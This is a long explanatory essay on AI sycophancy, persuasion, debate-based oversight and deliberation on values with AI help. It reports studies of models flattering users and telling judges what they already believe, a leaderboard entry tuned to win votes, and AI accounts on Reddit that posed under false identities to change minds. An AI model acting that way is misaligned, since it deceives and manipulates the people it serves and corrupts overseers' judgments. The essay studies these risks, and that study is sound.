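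The ordinary model gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. It still moved people away from that leaning on average, and on questions with a correct answer it improved their accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers think people learned enough from the model to outweigh its bias. Of the 249 experts they asked to predict the result, 82% expected the model to push people further toward their initial leaning.

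The more sycophantic model had a smaller moderating effect. People found it less useful and enjoyable, and seemed slightly less keen to use it again.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount of sycophancy with a larger amount. Users may therefore want validation only up to a point, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level users like best. The stakes also differed. People in a personal conflict have a reason to want to be in the right, while people making a paid decision have a reason to want good information, so competition for approval should favour accuracy more in the second case.

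### Votes on public leaderboards

AI companies also compete for votes on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' choices between anonymous answers, and they advertise their rankings. In August 2024, the site's operators reported that longer answers, and answers with more headings, lists and bold type, tended to win more votes. Length had by far the largest effect.

They introduced a correction called style control. It estimates how much style contributes to a vote:

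log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + b × difference in style,

where the log-odds is the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's, and the operators estimate b from all the votes. They then rank models by strength alone. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to winning 53% of the votes if both models wrote in the same style. When the operators applied the correction, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose.

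The correction treats padding and useful detail alike, so it may penalize a model whose answers are long because they contain more information. It also doesn't account for flattery or confident mistakes, because it adjusts only for features that someone has thought to measure.

In April 2025, Meta entered LMArena's rankings with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. It ranked second, and many of its answers were long, cheerful and full of emoji. The version that Meta released to the public ranked about thirtieth when LMArena tested it. A high ranking can therefore be a poor guide to the model that customers will use.

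### Whether sycophancy has fallen

Commercial pressure also rewards accuracy, because customers who rely on a model for programming or legal research may leave if it keeps making mistakes. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский from November 2026, describes a study by Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague. They selected 50 widely cited behaviours of language models from earlier papers and repeated the original tests on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared, on average about 16 months after researchers first described them. The newest models hardly ever invented references, but three faults, including sycophancy, had become worse.

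One would expect this if customers punish only the faults they notice. Anyone can discover an invented reference by looking it up, but people who receive undeserved agreement have little reason to suspect it.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend in sycophancy when they sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. The two studies measured sycophancy differently, and neither found a decline. According to BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026), researchers at UNESCO and University College London found that popular models quickly gave up established climate facts when users pushed back.

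Some models respond better than others to users in serious trouble. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 models on the same scripted conversation, in which a user became increasingly delusional over 30 days. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the situation as a clinical problem on day 3 and advised the user to stop the conversation. Two versions of GPT-5.1 first did so on days 7 and 14. GPT-4o took until at least day 21, but so did Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer than GPT-5.1, and four models never did either. Progress seems to depend on both the developer and the model's age. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports user wellbeing results broadly comparable to those of Claude Opus 5, although wellbeing covers much more than sycophancy.

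### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that campaigns and governments are using AI models to change many people's minds, and found very few. They should be able to do this if the models are as persuasive as the trials with British adults suggest.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of that but lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, there would have been a late swing towards the Republicans. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, but only 1.7% of them replied. Foreign influence operations also had little success. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point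 scale of how far an operation spread.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading someone who is already listening, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Participants in experiments have agreed to read what the AI writes, usually for money. Few people volunteer outside experiments. *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (虎嗅网, 2026), which discusses a news feature from the journal Science, mentions one case in which only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

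The cost of reaching people also limits how much a campaign gains from AI. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48–75 with a language model and about $100 by traditional methods. Generating the arguments costs almost nothing, so most of the cost must come from finding people who will listen.

### What the missing evidence can show

A lack of visible effects is informative only if real effects would have been visible. In Tadepalli's example, a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1.7% reply. Of those 1,700 people, 10–20% (170 to 340) would stay in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more. If the chatbot changed the votes of one in ten of them, which would be remarkably persuasive, the campaign would gain 17 to 34 votes, too few for any poll to detect. The lack of a visible effect would be strong evidence that such messages don't swing elections,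 but almost no evidence of how persuasive the chatbot is once a conversation begins.

The advertising figures are even harder to interpret. The Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements, and polls would already include anyone the advertisements had persuaded early in the campaign. Advertisements are also static, and Simon reports that conversations with AI were 41–52% more persuasive than static messages in the largest trial. Competing advertisements are unlikely to have hidden an effect by cancelling each other out, because one party did nearly all the spending on AI advertisements in these elections.

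Reports on influence operations cover only the ones that someone detected. An operation that persuaded people without arousing suspicion would be missing from them.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, trusts the real-world record more than the experiments and places current AI between the average person and the average professional at persuasion, broadly defined. Linch also thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Even the evidence about behaviour is limited. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised nearly three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers, but Linch points out that the donations were fractions of a pound.

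One experiment outside the laboratory did find a large effect. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Linch reports that the AI accounts were more successful at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's users. Some of the accounts used false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, which readers couldn't check. Readers had also come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, so the AI didn't have to compete for their attention.

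ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and they usually start the conversation themselves. The difficulty of getting people's attention therefore protects them from influence campaigns much more than from AI assistants. If assistants gradually made users more certain of what they already believed, election results and reports on influence operations would probably not show it.

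## Testing persuasion where answers cannot be checked

Researchers have measured the truth advantage almost entirely on questions with known answers. But people also ask AI systems about next year's economy, the nature of free will and whether to forgive a friend. On such questions, researchers can still count how often an argument convinces people, but they can't check how often those people were right to be convinced.

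### Why an answer key may be missing

There are four main reasons why a question may have no answer key.

- The answer will come later. Nobody knows who will win next year's election, but everyone will find out.
- The answer exists but costs too much to check. An AI system might write a 300-page review of whether a chemical causes cancer, and a team of specialists might need a year to go through it.
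- Experts dispute the answer. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether people can have free will if every event has a prior cause, and neither side has an argument that the other accepts.
- People dispute whether there is an answer at all. It may be a fact that lying to a dying friend is wrong, or that one novel is better than another, or there may be no such facts.

Selecting for truth means the same thing for forecasts and expensive research as it does for a reading test, but for questions of value, its meaning depends on what makes an answer correct.

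### What it would mean to track the truth about values

Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. One is 70 and arrived first, and the other is 30.

A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts, can keep the definition of truth advantage used so far. On this view, one patient has the stronger claim regardless of what anyone believes. But the advantage is hard to measure, because realists disagree about what the moral facts are.

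Another view is that the correct answer is the one a person would endorse on reflection. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe this as the answer people would give if they could avoid their biases, knew everything and could think for as long as they liked, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The correct answer may then differ between listeners. If Maria would end up favouring the younger patient and Tom the one who arrived first, the same argument could lead Maria towards her correct answer and Tom away from his. Researchers would have to measure the truth advantage separately for each of them. Irving and Askell also doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, whose moral judgments depend only partly on reasoning.

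Someone who denies that there is any standard of moral truth must say that no argument can bring people closer to the truth about who should get the ventilator. But they can still object if a speaker lies about the patients' chances of survival or talks listeners into contradicting their own principles. Researchers can test for both faults, but these tests measure factual accuracy and consistency, not whether the moral conclusion is right.

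Irving and Askell take no position on whether some actions are objectively good. They point out that even if some are, developers cannot yet use objective goodness as a training target.

### Hiding answers that the researchers know

Debate is meant for questions without a known correct answer, but researchers need known answers to test whether it works. Irving and Askell therefore suggest starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge doesn't, then moving gradually towards harder and more value-laden ones.

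"AI Safety via Debate" describes a simple game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lies about it to a judge who can't see it. The debaters can draw rectangles around parts of the picture, and at the end each can reveal a single pixel. In informal play, the honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas, until one pixel was enough to expose the lie.

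A judge could catch a lying debater by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. People find it hard to invent details that quickly, but an AI model might not. The judge's success with human debaters can therefore depend on a weakness that AI debaters may not have.

Extrapolating from such experiments also assumes that people who judge well on checkable questions will judge well on others. Irving and Askell treat this as an open question. One reason to doubt it is that questions usually have answer keys because somebody found a way to settle them, which likely makes them more demonstrable than questions nobody has settled. Even when Carro and colleagues chose little-known subjects for their 2026 experiments, they needed statements they could label true or false.

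When judges couldn't see the story, debate helped mainly by showing them verified quotations. But in the ventilator case, both sides might accept every fact and disagree only about what matters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that when a judge verifies the right proposition, a debater can still steer the judge towards a strategically chosen interpretation.

### Relying on experts

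Expert agreement can also substitute for a checkable answer. Irving and Askell propose that two specialists debate before a layperson, on questions whose answers are agreed on in the specialists' field. They consider this agreement only an approximation of the truth, but good enough for a useful experiment.

In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, the judge, a layperson, believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't correct the misunderstanding because they hadn't noticed it. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout.

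Experts often disagree on the questions where people most need guidance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent track records, put it at 0.12%. A speaker could cite well-qualified people in support of either figure.

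Even when experts agree, rewarding a speaker for leading judges to the experts' answer will teach it to defend the experts' mistakes along with their correct beliefs.

### Waiting for the outcome

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) gave groups of three AI models 202 forecasting questions whose outcomes the researchers later knew. The models made separate forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then revised their own.

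Schneider and Schramm scored each group by its average log loss,

−log p,

where p is the probability that the group gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better. When three different models had the same information, their log loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481 after they read one another's reasoning. That is like raising the probability of the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. Groups made up of three copies of one model did not improve.

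The gain was small, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant. The models' task was to make good forecasts, not to win an argument. But researchers could test persuasion in the same way by assigning speakers to argue for opposite forecasts and waiting to see which forecast was right.

Waiting for answers can take a long time. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks to humanity, in which 169 people had incentives to forecast accurately and argue persuasively. Only 38 of the 172 questions have known outcomes, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on those 38, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The results so far therefore give little reason to trust one group more than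 the other about the rest of the century.

The 22 participants in the project on AI risk looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds the most. Even a very informative event might not make them agree. Suppose an event is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't. After seeing it, someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 20% should move to 50%, and someone who had put it at 0.12% should move to about 0.5%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but their estimates still differ by a factor of about 100.

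The hospital can find out which patient survived, but there may never be an outcome that shows which one should have had the ventilator.

### Checking for consistency

If a judge gives conflicting answers to two wordings of the same question, at least one answer is wrong. Researchers can detect this error without knowing the right answer.

Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers, randomly giving them White- or African American-sounding names. The name significantly changed an otherwise identical applicant's chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter. Researchers could therefore test whether debate makes names less likely to influence judges.

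This catches some errors but can't show that an answer is right. An employer who ignores names and always prefers tall applicants would pass.

Researchers can also have the speakers swap sides. If the judge always sides with the same speaker, the verdict probably depends on the speaker's skill. If the judge always chooses the same answer, that answer may have better arguments, or the judge may have decided before hearing any.

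### Checking whether a belief lasts

People might have more reason to trust a conclusion that they still accept after hearing the best reply to it, but it is hard to know whether they have heard that reply. If the argument for a falsehood is obfuscated, people may still believe the falsehood after hearing every reply that anyone can offer.

It is easier to measure whether a belief lasts. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued from moral rules that people should not break, and the other argued for whatever produced the most well-being overall. Each chatbot made the people who talked to it more inclined toward its approach.

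| Tendency | Difference between the groups after the conversations | Difference two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| To follow moral rules | 0.90 standard deviations | 0.53 |
| To maximize well-being | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.73 |

The researchers assigned people to the chatbots at random, so the lasting difference came from the chatbots. The two tendencies often lead to different actions, though they are not strict opposites. Both changes lasted, so a moral view's persistence is poor evidence that it is correct. But neither chatbot faced an opponent, so the experiment doesn't show whether the changes would have survived a good reply.

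### Looking for convergence

If people with opposite views hear the arguments and end up agreeing, the arguments may have led them to the truth. But a persuader can also produce agreement deliberately. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various actions were on a scale from 1 to 9, then discussed some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5.

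Among the 26 people with ratings on both sides, the low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Two weeks later, the averages were 4.7 and 7.0. Two people who started on opposite sides about an action would therefore tend to move closer together, but only because the researchers designed the chatbot to push them towards the middle. Participants found this chatbot no more or less convincing than a neutral one that didn't discuss morality.

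Extreme ratings also tend to move towards the middle when people simply answer twice. The actions people discussed with the neutral chatbot had an average rating of 5.4, so they are a poor check for this effect. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled it out.

Whether AI models agree can depend on which one answers first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models decide who was to blame in 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum, chosen because the forum's users disagreed about them. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered at the same time, they agreed in the first round in 66% of cases. When they took turns, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time if Claude went first and 40% of the time if GPT-4.1 did.

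GPT-4.1 was very likely to adopt a verdict it had just read, but it rarely changed one it had already given. In the simultaneous debates with Claude, it changed its verdict in only 3% of cases, while Claude changed in 28%. When the three main models took turns, they agreed on nearly every dispute. But changing the order of speakers could change the verdicts, so agreement alone does not show that the arguments settled these questions.

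### How a falsehood could pass

A false belief about stomach ulcers would have passed most of these tests. Until the 1980s, most doctors thought that stress and excess acid caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then discovered that a bacterium caused most of them.

Before that discovery, experts agreed on the wrong explanation, and rewording the question wouldn't have changed their answer. They also had a good reply to sceptics, because drugs that reduced stomach acid healed ulcers. Doctors in different countries accepted the theory, but many had learned it from the same medical literature. A layperson who was good at judging other medical debates would probably have accepted it too. Waiting eventually exposed the mistake, but a comparable discovery may never expose a moral mistake.

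Using several tests helps less if they share a weakness, just as a larger jury helps less if its members make the same mistakes. A single widespread misconception could let a false claim pass every test.

### Models that argue for their own opinions

A model's own opinion might also substitute for ground truth, especially if the model argues more persuasively for it than against it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do so on subjective questions. They point out that a speaker lies only if it believes what it says is false. A model that sincerely believes a wrong answer might defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the right one.

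The researchers started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas and some matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models each question five times and treated a model's most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any for which a model's answer changed, leaving 145.

The models debated one another in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and argued for both answers to every question. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended the answer they had favoured beforehand. Models that argued alone were also more persuasive when they defended their own answer.

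The researchers then had another judge, GPT-5, compare individual arguments that the same model had written for each side. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the model's own opinion as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though the models were less persuasive when they argued that side.

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI. A simpler explanation for both results is that the judge already agreed with the models. Many of the questions were easy, such as whether a court judge should take a bribe or whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications. A debater who must defend the bribe needs a more elaborate case and will probably still lose.

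The verdicts support this explanation. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question and chose its more common answer 84.5% of the time on average. Tossing a coin would have produced about 58%. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the judge's own opinions probably mattered a great deal. They interpret the debaters' results as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but this support is weak if the judge's prior opinions largely determined its verdicts.

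The researchers also let models choose which side to defend. Models often switched to the judge's side when the researchers described the judge as someone likely to hold the opposite opinion, but rarely switched when given no description. A speaker that chooses its own claims may therefore tell listeners what they already think, and subjective questions have no answer key to reveal this.

A model's prior belief comes from the text it learned from and the answers its developers rewarded. Different training could have produced a different belief, so the prior belief is not ground truth. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's simultaneous debates, GPT-4.1 initially cleared the person who posted the dispute in 79% of cases, and Claude did so in 56%. The two models disagreed about a third of the time, so they can't both be a reliable source of truth. Asking a model the same question five times shows how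 stable its answer is, but the model could be wrong every time.

### Training on tasks with no automatic check

Google DeepMind's researchers hope to use debate to train models on "fuzzy" tasks, which can't be graded automatically. In their blog post about debate training, Kenton and colleagues' examples include writing well, making judgments of taste and doing open-ended research. Even programming is partly fuzzy, because good code should be easy to maintain as well as pass its tests.

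Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits they found in mathematics carry over to tasks without verifiable answers. They think an AI judge may be much worse at distinguishing sound reasoning from persuasive or sycophantic arguments on such tasks.

For future experiments, they suggest training a small model with a small judge and using a more powerful judge, kept out of the training, in place of an answer key. If the small judge's approval rises and the powerful judge's doesn't, the model has probably learned to exploit the small judge. If both rise, the result is harder to interpret, because the two judges might share a weakness. Zhou found that judges not used in training also accepted more wrong answers afterwards. For questions of value, such as who should get a ventilator, it is also unclear what would make one judge better than another, since a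 model that is better at mathematics isn't necessarily a better authority on them.

Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify a judge's existing tendencies. Debaters can help biased judges correct their biases by pointing them out, provided the judges are willing to change their minds, but if judges enjoy hearing their prejudices confirmed, the winning debater may be the one that confirms them most skilfully. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works only for judges above some level of ability, but they call this an intuition and say the level could vary widely between questions.

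They also expect people to disagree about values even after unlimited reflection. When a decision depends on such a disagreement, they want an AI system to recognize this and either choose an action that is reasonable to all sides or leave the question for people to discuss further. Waiting isn't always possible. For example, a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve one way or the other. But they believe there is usually time to wait when the concern is long-term safety, and a system that waits doesn't have to persuade anyone that one side is right.

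## Arguments about long deliberation on values with AI help

When nobody can check an answer, people can put off irreversible decisions and keep arguing. Some philosophers think humanity should do this on a very large scale before it settles other planets or commits to one set of values. AI systems would probably supply many of the arguments, so the proposal depends partly on whether people who listen to very persuasive arguments for a long time end up with better views.

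### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes three phases for humanity, which *what is existential security* quotes. Humanity first makes extinction and other permanent catastrophes very unlikely. It then spends a long time working out which future would be best, a period Ord calls the long reflection. Finally, it tries to bring about the future it has chosen. *Long reflection*, a forum wiki entry, lists proposed lengths for this period, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the million years that the philosopher William MacAskill once suggested.

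MacAskill favors waiting because people have often been confident in views that now seem abominable. In an interview reproduced in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), he gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but defended slavery. MacAskill thinks people today are probably making equally large mistakes.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill warns of value lock-in, an event that makes one value system, or one set of value systems, last for an extremely long time. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* lists a world government and a dominating AI among his examples. He wants a "morally exploratory" world instead. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said the right values should guide the future, "rather than whichever happened to win out".

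Ord's main safeguard is to make humanity secure first, so that nobody has to settle the debate in a hurry. MacAskill would commit society only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as empathy, cooperation and a better understanding of the world. He also accepts that, to keep debate open, a society may have to fix certain institutions in place so that no one set of values takes over. He calls this the lock-in paradox.

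Such rules could forbid a group from conquering its rivals, but a rule against persuading them would end the debate. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A society could try to ban only manipulation, but an obfuscated argument could pass as persuasion because all its steps are open to inspection and nobody can find the false one.

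### How AI could corrupt the debate

The computer engineer Wei Dai worries that AI systems could corrupt people's values even while trying to help. Image classifiers can be accurate on ordinary pictures and badly wrong on slightly altered ones, and Dai suspects that human values are likewise reliable only in a limited range of familiar situations. An AI that searches for whatever people find most compelling could end up outside that range. Asked for help with a moral question, it might produce an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

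Dai also expects some people to use AI to change other people's values on purpose. An attacker can easily measure success when training the AI, by checking whether the listener has accepted the new values. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to measure that.

This contest favours people who are already certain, because they can tell their AI to block any message that might change their minds. People who think they may be wrong would lose the chance to learn if they did this, so they stay exposed to persuasion.

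In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate, examines the assumption that people with trustworthy AI and similar resources could copy whatever an AI with bad goals could do to gain influence. Persuasion is one area where this might fail, because most people want their values to develop through conversation, while an AI with fixed goals loses nothing by ignoring everyone else.

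Beth Barnes argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that AI might become very persuasive before it becomes dangerous in other ways, partly because developers can easily train on whether people changed their minds. People might then be worse at reasoning together just when they have to make important decisions about AI. She was unsure whether to count this as a separate danger or as part of the wider problem of controlling AI.

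In that case the damage would come before any long reflection began. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, makes a similar point about the value of leaving decisions to our descendants. He argues that if careful, open-minded people end up in charge, most bad futures have already been avoided. He sees a greater danger that events pass a point of no return before such people have control.

Past moral progress gives only limited reassurance that long deliberation would go well. A commenter on *decoupling deliberation from competition* suggests that deliberation may have got as far as it did only because of competition. On this account, the reasoning habits of the European Enlightenment spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered. Deliberation in a secure world without such pressure would be untested.

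### How a small bias could add up

An invented illustration shows why the length of the debate matters. Half of a population holds a true view and half holds a false one. In each round of argument, the odds in favour of the false view, meaning its supporters divided by its opponents, rise by 5%. After 50 rounds the odds are

1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 11.5,

so about 92% of people hold the false view. If the true view gains 5% a round instead, only 8% do.

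The first round moves the false view from 50% to 51.2%. If each person gave a single verdict, an experiment would need about 13,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small. Most of the experiments on human listeners were much smaller, so they couldn't have shown whether a bias that small favors true or false views.

The calculation leaves out new evidence and correction. Suppose that after each round of argument, some of the people who hold the false view change their minds for good reasons. The table shows the share who still hold that view.

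| What happens each round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| False view gains 5% in odds | 62% | 92% | 99% |
| The same, and 2% of its holders are corrected | 52% | 56% | 57% |
| The same, and 5% of its holders are corrected | 39% | 20% | 12% |
| True view gains 5% in odds | 38% | 8% | 1% |

A modest rate of correction is enough to overcome the bias. Correction on a medical question can come from a trial or a discovery, but on a question of value it may have to come from more argument, which could have the same bias.

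The bias also has to keep favouring the same view. If it were equally likely to favour either view in each round, the split after 50 rounds would typically be within about nine points of even. In a real debate, people would also run out of new arguments, and those easiest to persuade would change their minds first.

### Reasons to expect improvement

The hopeful case is that people could defend themselves with the same AI tools that cause the worry. Anyone who hears a persuasive AI could ask an equally capable one to argue the other side. The first AI would then need an argument that survives a skilled search for flaws, which is much harder to find than one that merely pleases a listener. People could also have their own AI read messages first and point out tricks. Debate experiments give this some support, though mostly on questions where the opponent could point to something the judge could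 verify. Dai's problem still applies to an AI that screens messages, because someone has to train it to recognize bad philosophical arguments.

Time is especially helpful for checking obfuscated arguments. In the hundred-step argument from the theory of debate, the opponent could challenge only one step, but a society with centuries to deliberate could check them all. If each reader independently has a 5% chance of noticing the false step, the chance that at least one of 100 readers notices it is more than 99%. The false step would still go unnoticed if everyone shared the intuition that hides it.

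People can also reason explicitly about situations unlike any their ancestors faced, and have often done it well. They can check intuition and explicit reasoning against each other, and a conflict between the two is a sign that something is wrong. Dai replies that both can err in the same direction, especially when people want a particular conclusion. But others often don't want that conclusion. *The Long (Self-)Correction* points out that moral self-correction often comes from other people, and expresses doubt that one person thinking in a room would ever arrive at the right ethics.

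*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a working prototype of a tool for assessing arguments, which Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. It records each argument's premises, along with a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. Users can challenge that claim as well as the premises, and later inquiries can build on the record. Pensatura can also check formalized arguments with Lean, a proof checker that mathematicians use.

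Someone might argue that a hospital should give its only ventilator to whichever patient would gain the most years of life, that the younger patient would gain more, and that the younger patient should therefore have it. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the first premise, the one people disagree about, is true. Still, a reader who dislikes the conclusion would know what to dispute, and the person making the argument couldn't hide a weak step among strong ones.

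*Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) proposes a wider set of tools, including automated forecasting and personal assistants that help people act on their long-term values. These are designs, so nobody yet knows whether they would improve people's judgment.

*For A Deep Reflection*, a recent essay supporting an AI-assisted version of Ord's proposal, makes a more general argument. We are unlikely to reflect exactly the right amount now, so if more reflection wouldn't improve a huge decision, less reflection probably would. Hardly anyone believes that less would be better. This is a good reason to expect more reflection to help in ordinary conditions. It is less convincing when the extra reflection comes with much more persuasive speakers, because the two changes could have opposite effects.

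A reader of the essay objected that any step of reasoning may be wrong, so people who reason for a long time without testing their conclusions against the world are likely to end up badly wrong. The reader would rather let people try things and reflect as they go. That would provide the correction missing from the first row of the table, but some of what people tried might be irreversible.

### Who does the reflecting

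*For A Deep Reflection* predicts that AI will do more reflecting in a few years than people could do in a thousand. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, thinks AI can speed up learning, which means forming more accurate beliefs, but not what he calls becoming, which means changing what one values.

Suppose an AI simulates a thousand years of someone's reflection and reports that they would end up caring most about producing a certain kind of crystal. The person still wouldn't care about crystals, because they would have to go through the reflection themselves to acquire the new value. A different way of reflecting might also have led to a different value. In an essay for Forethought, a research organization that studies rapid AI progress, Torges concludes that finishing this reflection in months would mean handing the future to beings whose values we might find alien.

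His argument also weakens one safeguard against persuasion. If a person's values are supposed to change, they can't detect manipulation by noticing that their values have changed. Torges suggests judging an adviser by its methods instead, as people do with mentors and friends. He thinks audits might reveal some of what matters for judging AI systems this way.

In the 2018 interviews, MacAskill wanted AI to supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, and people to make the judgments. He thought it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what was right and then do it, though he allowed for a gradual transfer of decisions over a long period. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, proposing that AI make most high-stakes decisions once it is aligned and well tested, and that its own values keep changing in response to moral arguments.

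This would protect decisions from human weaknesses, but the AI would then have to resist bad arguments itself, and an argument that fooled one copy of a model might fool all of them. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that AI will in any case face philosophical questions that people can't answer for it, so it matters how it reasons about them.

Even good deliberation may not lead people to agree. MacAskill said in 2018 that if there is a correct moral view, he hoped well-informed people with enough time would converge on it. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it unlikely that most people would both find the right view and be motivated to act on it, even with superintelligent advice. They think much of today's moral agreement is instrumental. For example, people with very different ultimate goals can all want peace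 and prosperity, but they may disagree once they have both.

If so, a society might do better to divide resources among several views than to wait for one to win. MacAskill had already suggested a compromise in which some parts of civilization pursue art and flourishing and others pursue bliss. Dividing resources would also reduce the damage from a persuasive falsehood, because it would not determine how all of them are used.

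### Arguments that a listener cannot refute

Individuals face the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), Scott Alexander recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously right. The rebuttals then seemed obviously right, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only when he read other fringe historians, who were just as convincing but contradicted one another. He concluded that, on such subjects, finding an argument convincing was almost no evidence that it was correct, so he stopped trying to evaluate the arguments and trusted the experts.

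This reasoning is sound if the speaker could have argued equally well for a false claim, because being convinced is then hardly evidence that the claim is true. It also explains why ordinary people who dismiss a clever argument may be acting more sensibly than those who follow it. Someone who follows every argument they can't refute will eventually encounter one for giving away their savings or joining a violent movement.

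The rule has a serious drawback, because it blocks true surprising conclusions along with false ones. Most ancient Greeks would have found an argument against slavery surprising. *For A Deep Reflection* expects many of the best things humanity could do to seem weird at first, so the rule would reject them too. If everyone in a society followed the rule, their caution would lock in the values that were common at the start.

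Alexander accepts this drawback and is glad that some people never learn to ignore arguments. He thinks these people are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but that only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. Others can wait to see which of their ideas turn out to be right. That arrangement works only if the cautious majority eventually listens and can judge the ideas by something other than how convincing they sound.

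A listener can also separate believing an argument from acting on it. Suppose an AI argues that someone should cut off a close friend, and they can't refute the argument. They could ask another AI for the best reply, discuss it with people who don't share their assumptions, and wait a few months. In the meantime they could see the friend less often, which is easy to undo. More drastic and permanent actions deserve more of this checking. Someone who treats an unrefuted argument as a reason to investigate can still be persuaded by a correct one, but more slowly, and sometimes the delay does harm. For example, a slave owner who had doubts about slavery but waited for a consensus would have kept people enslaved in the meantime.
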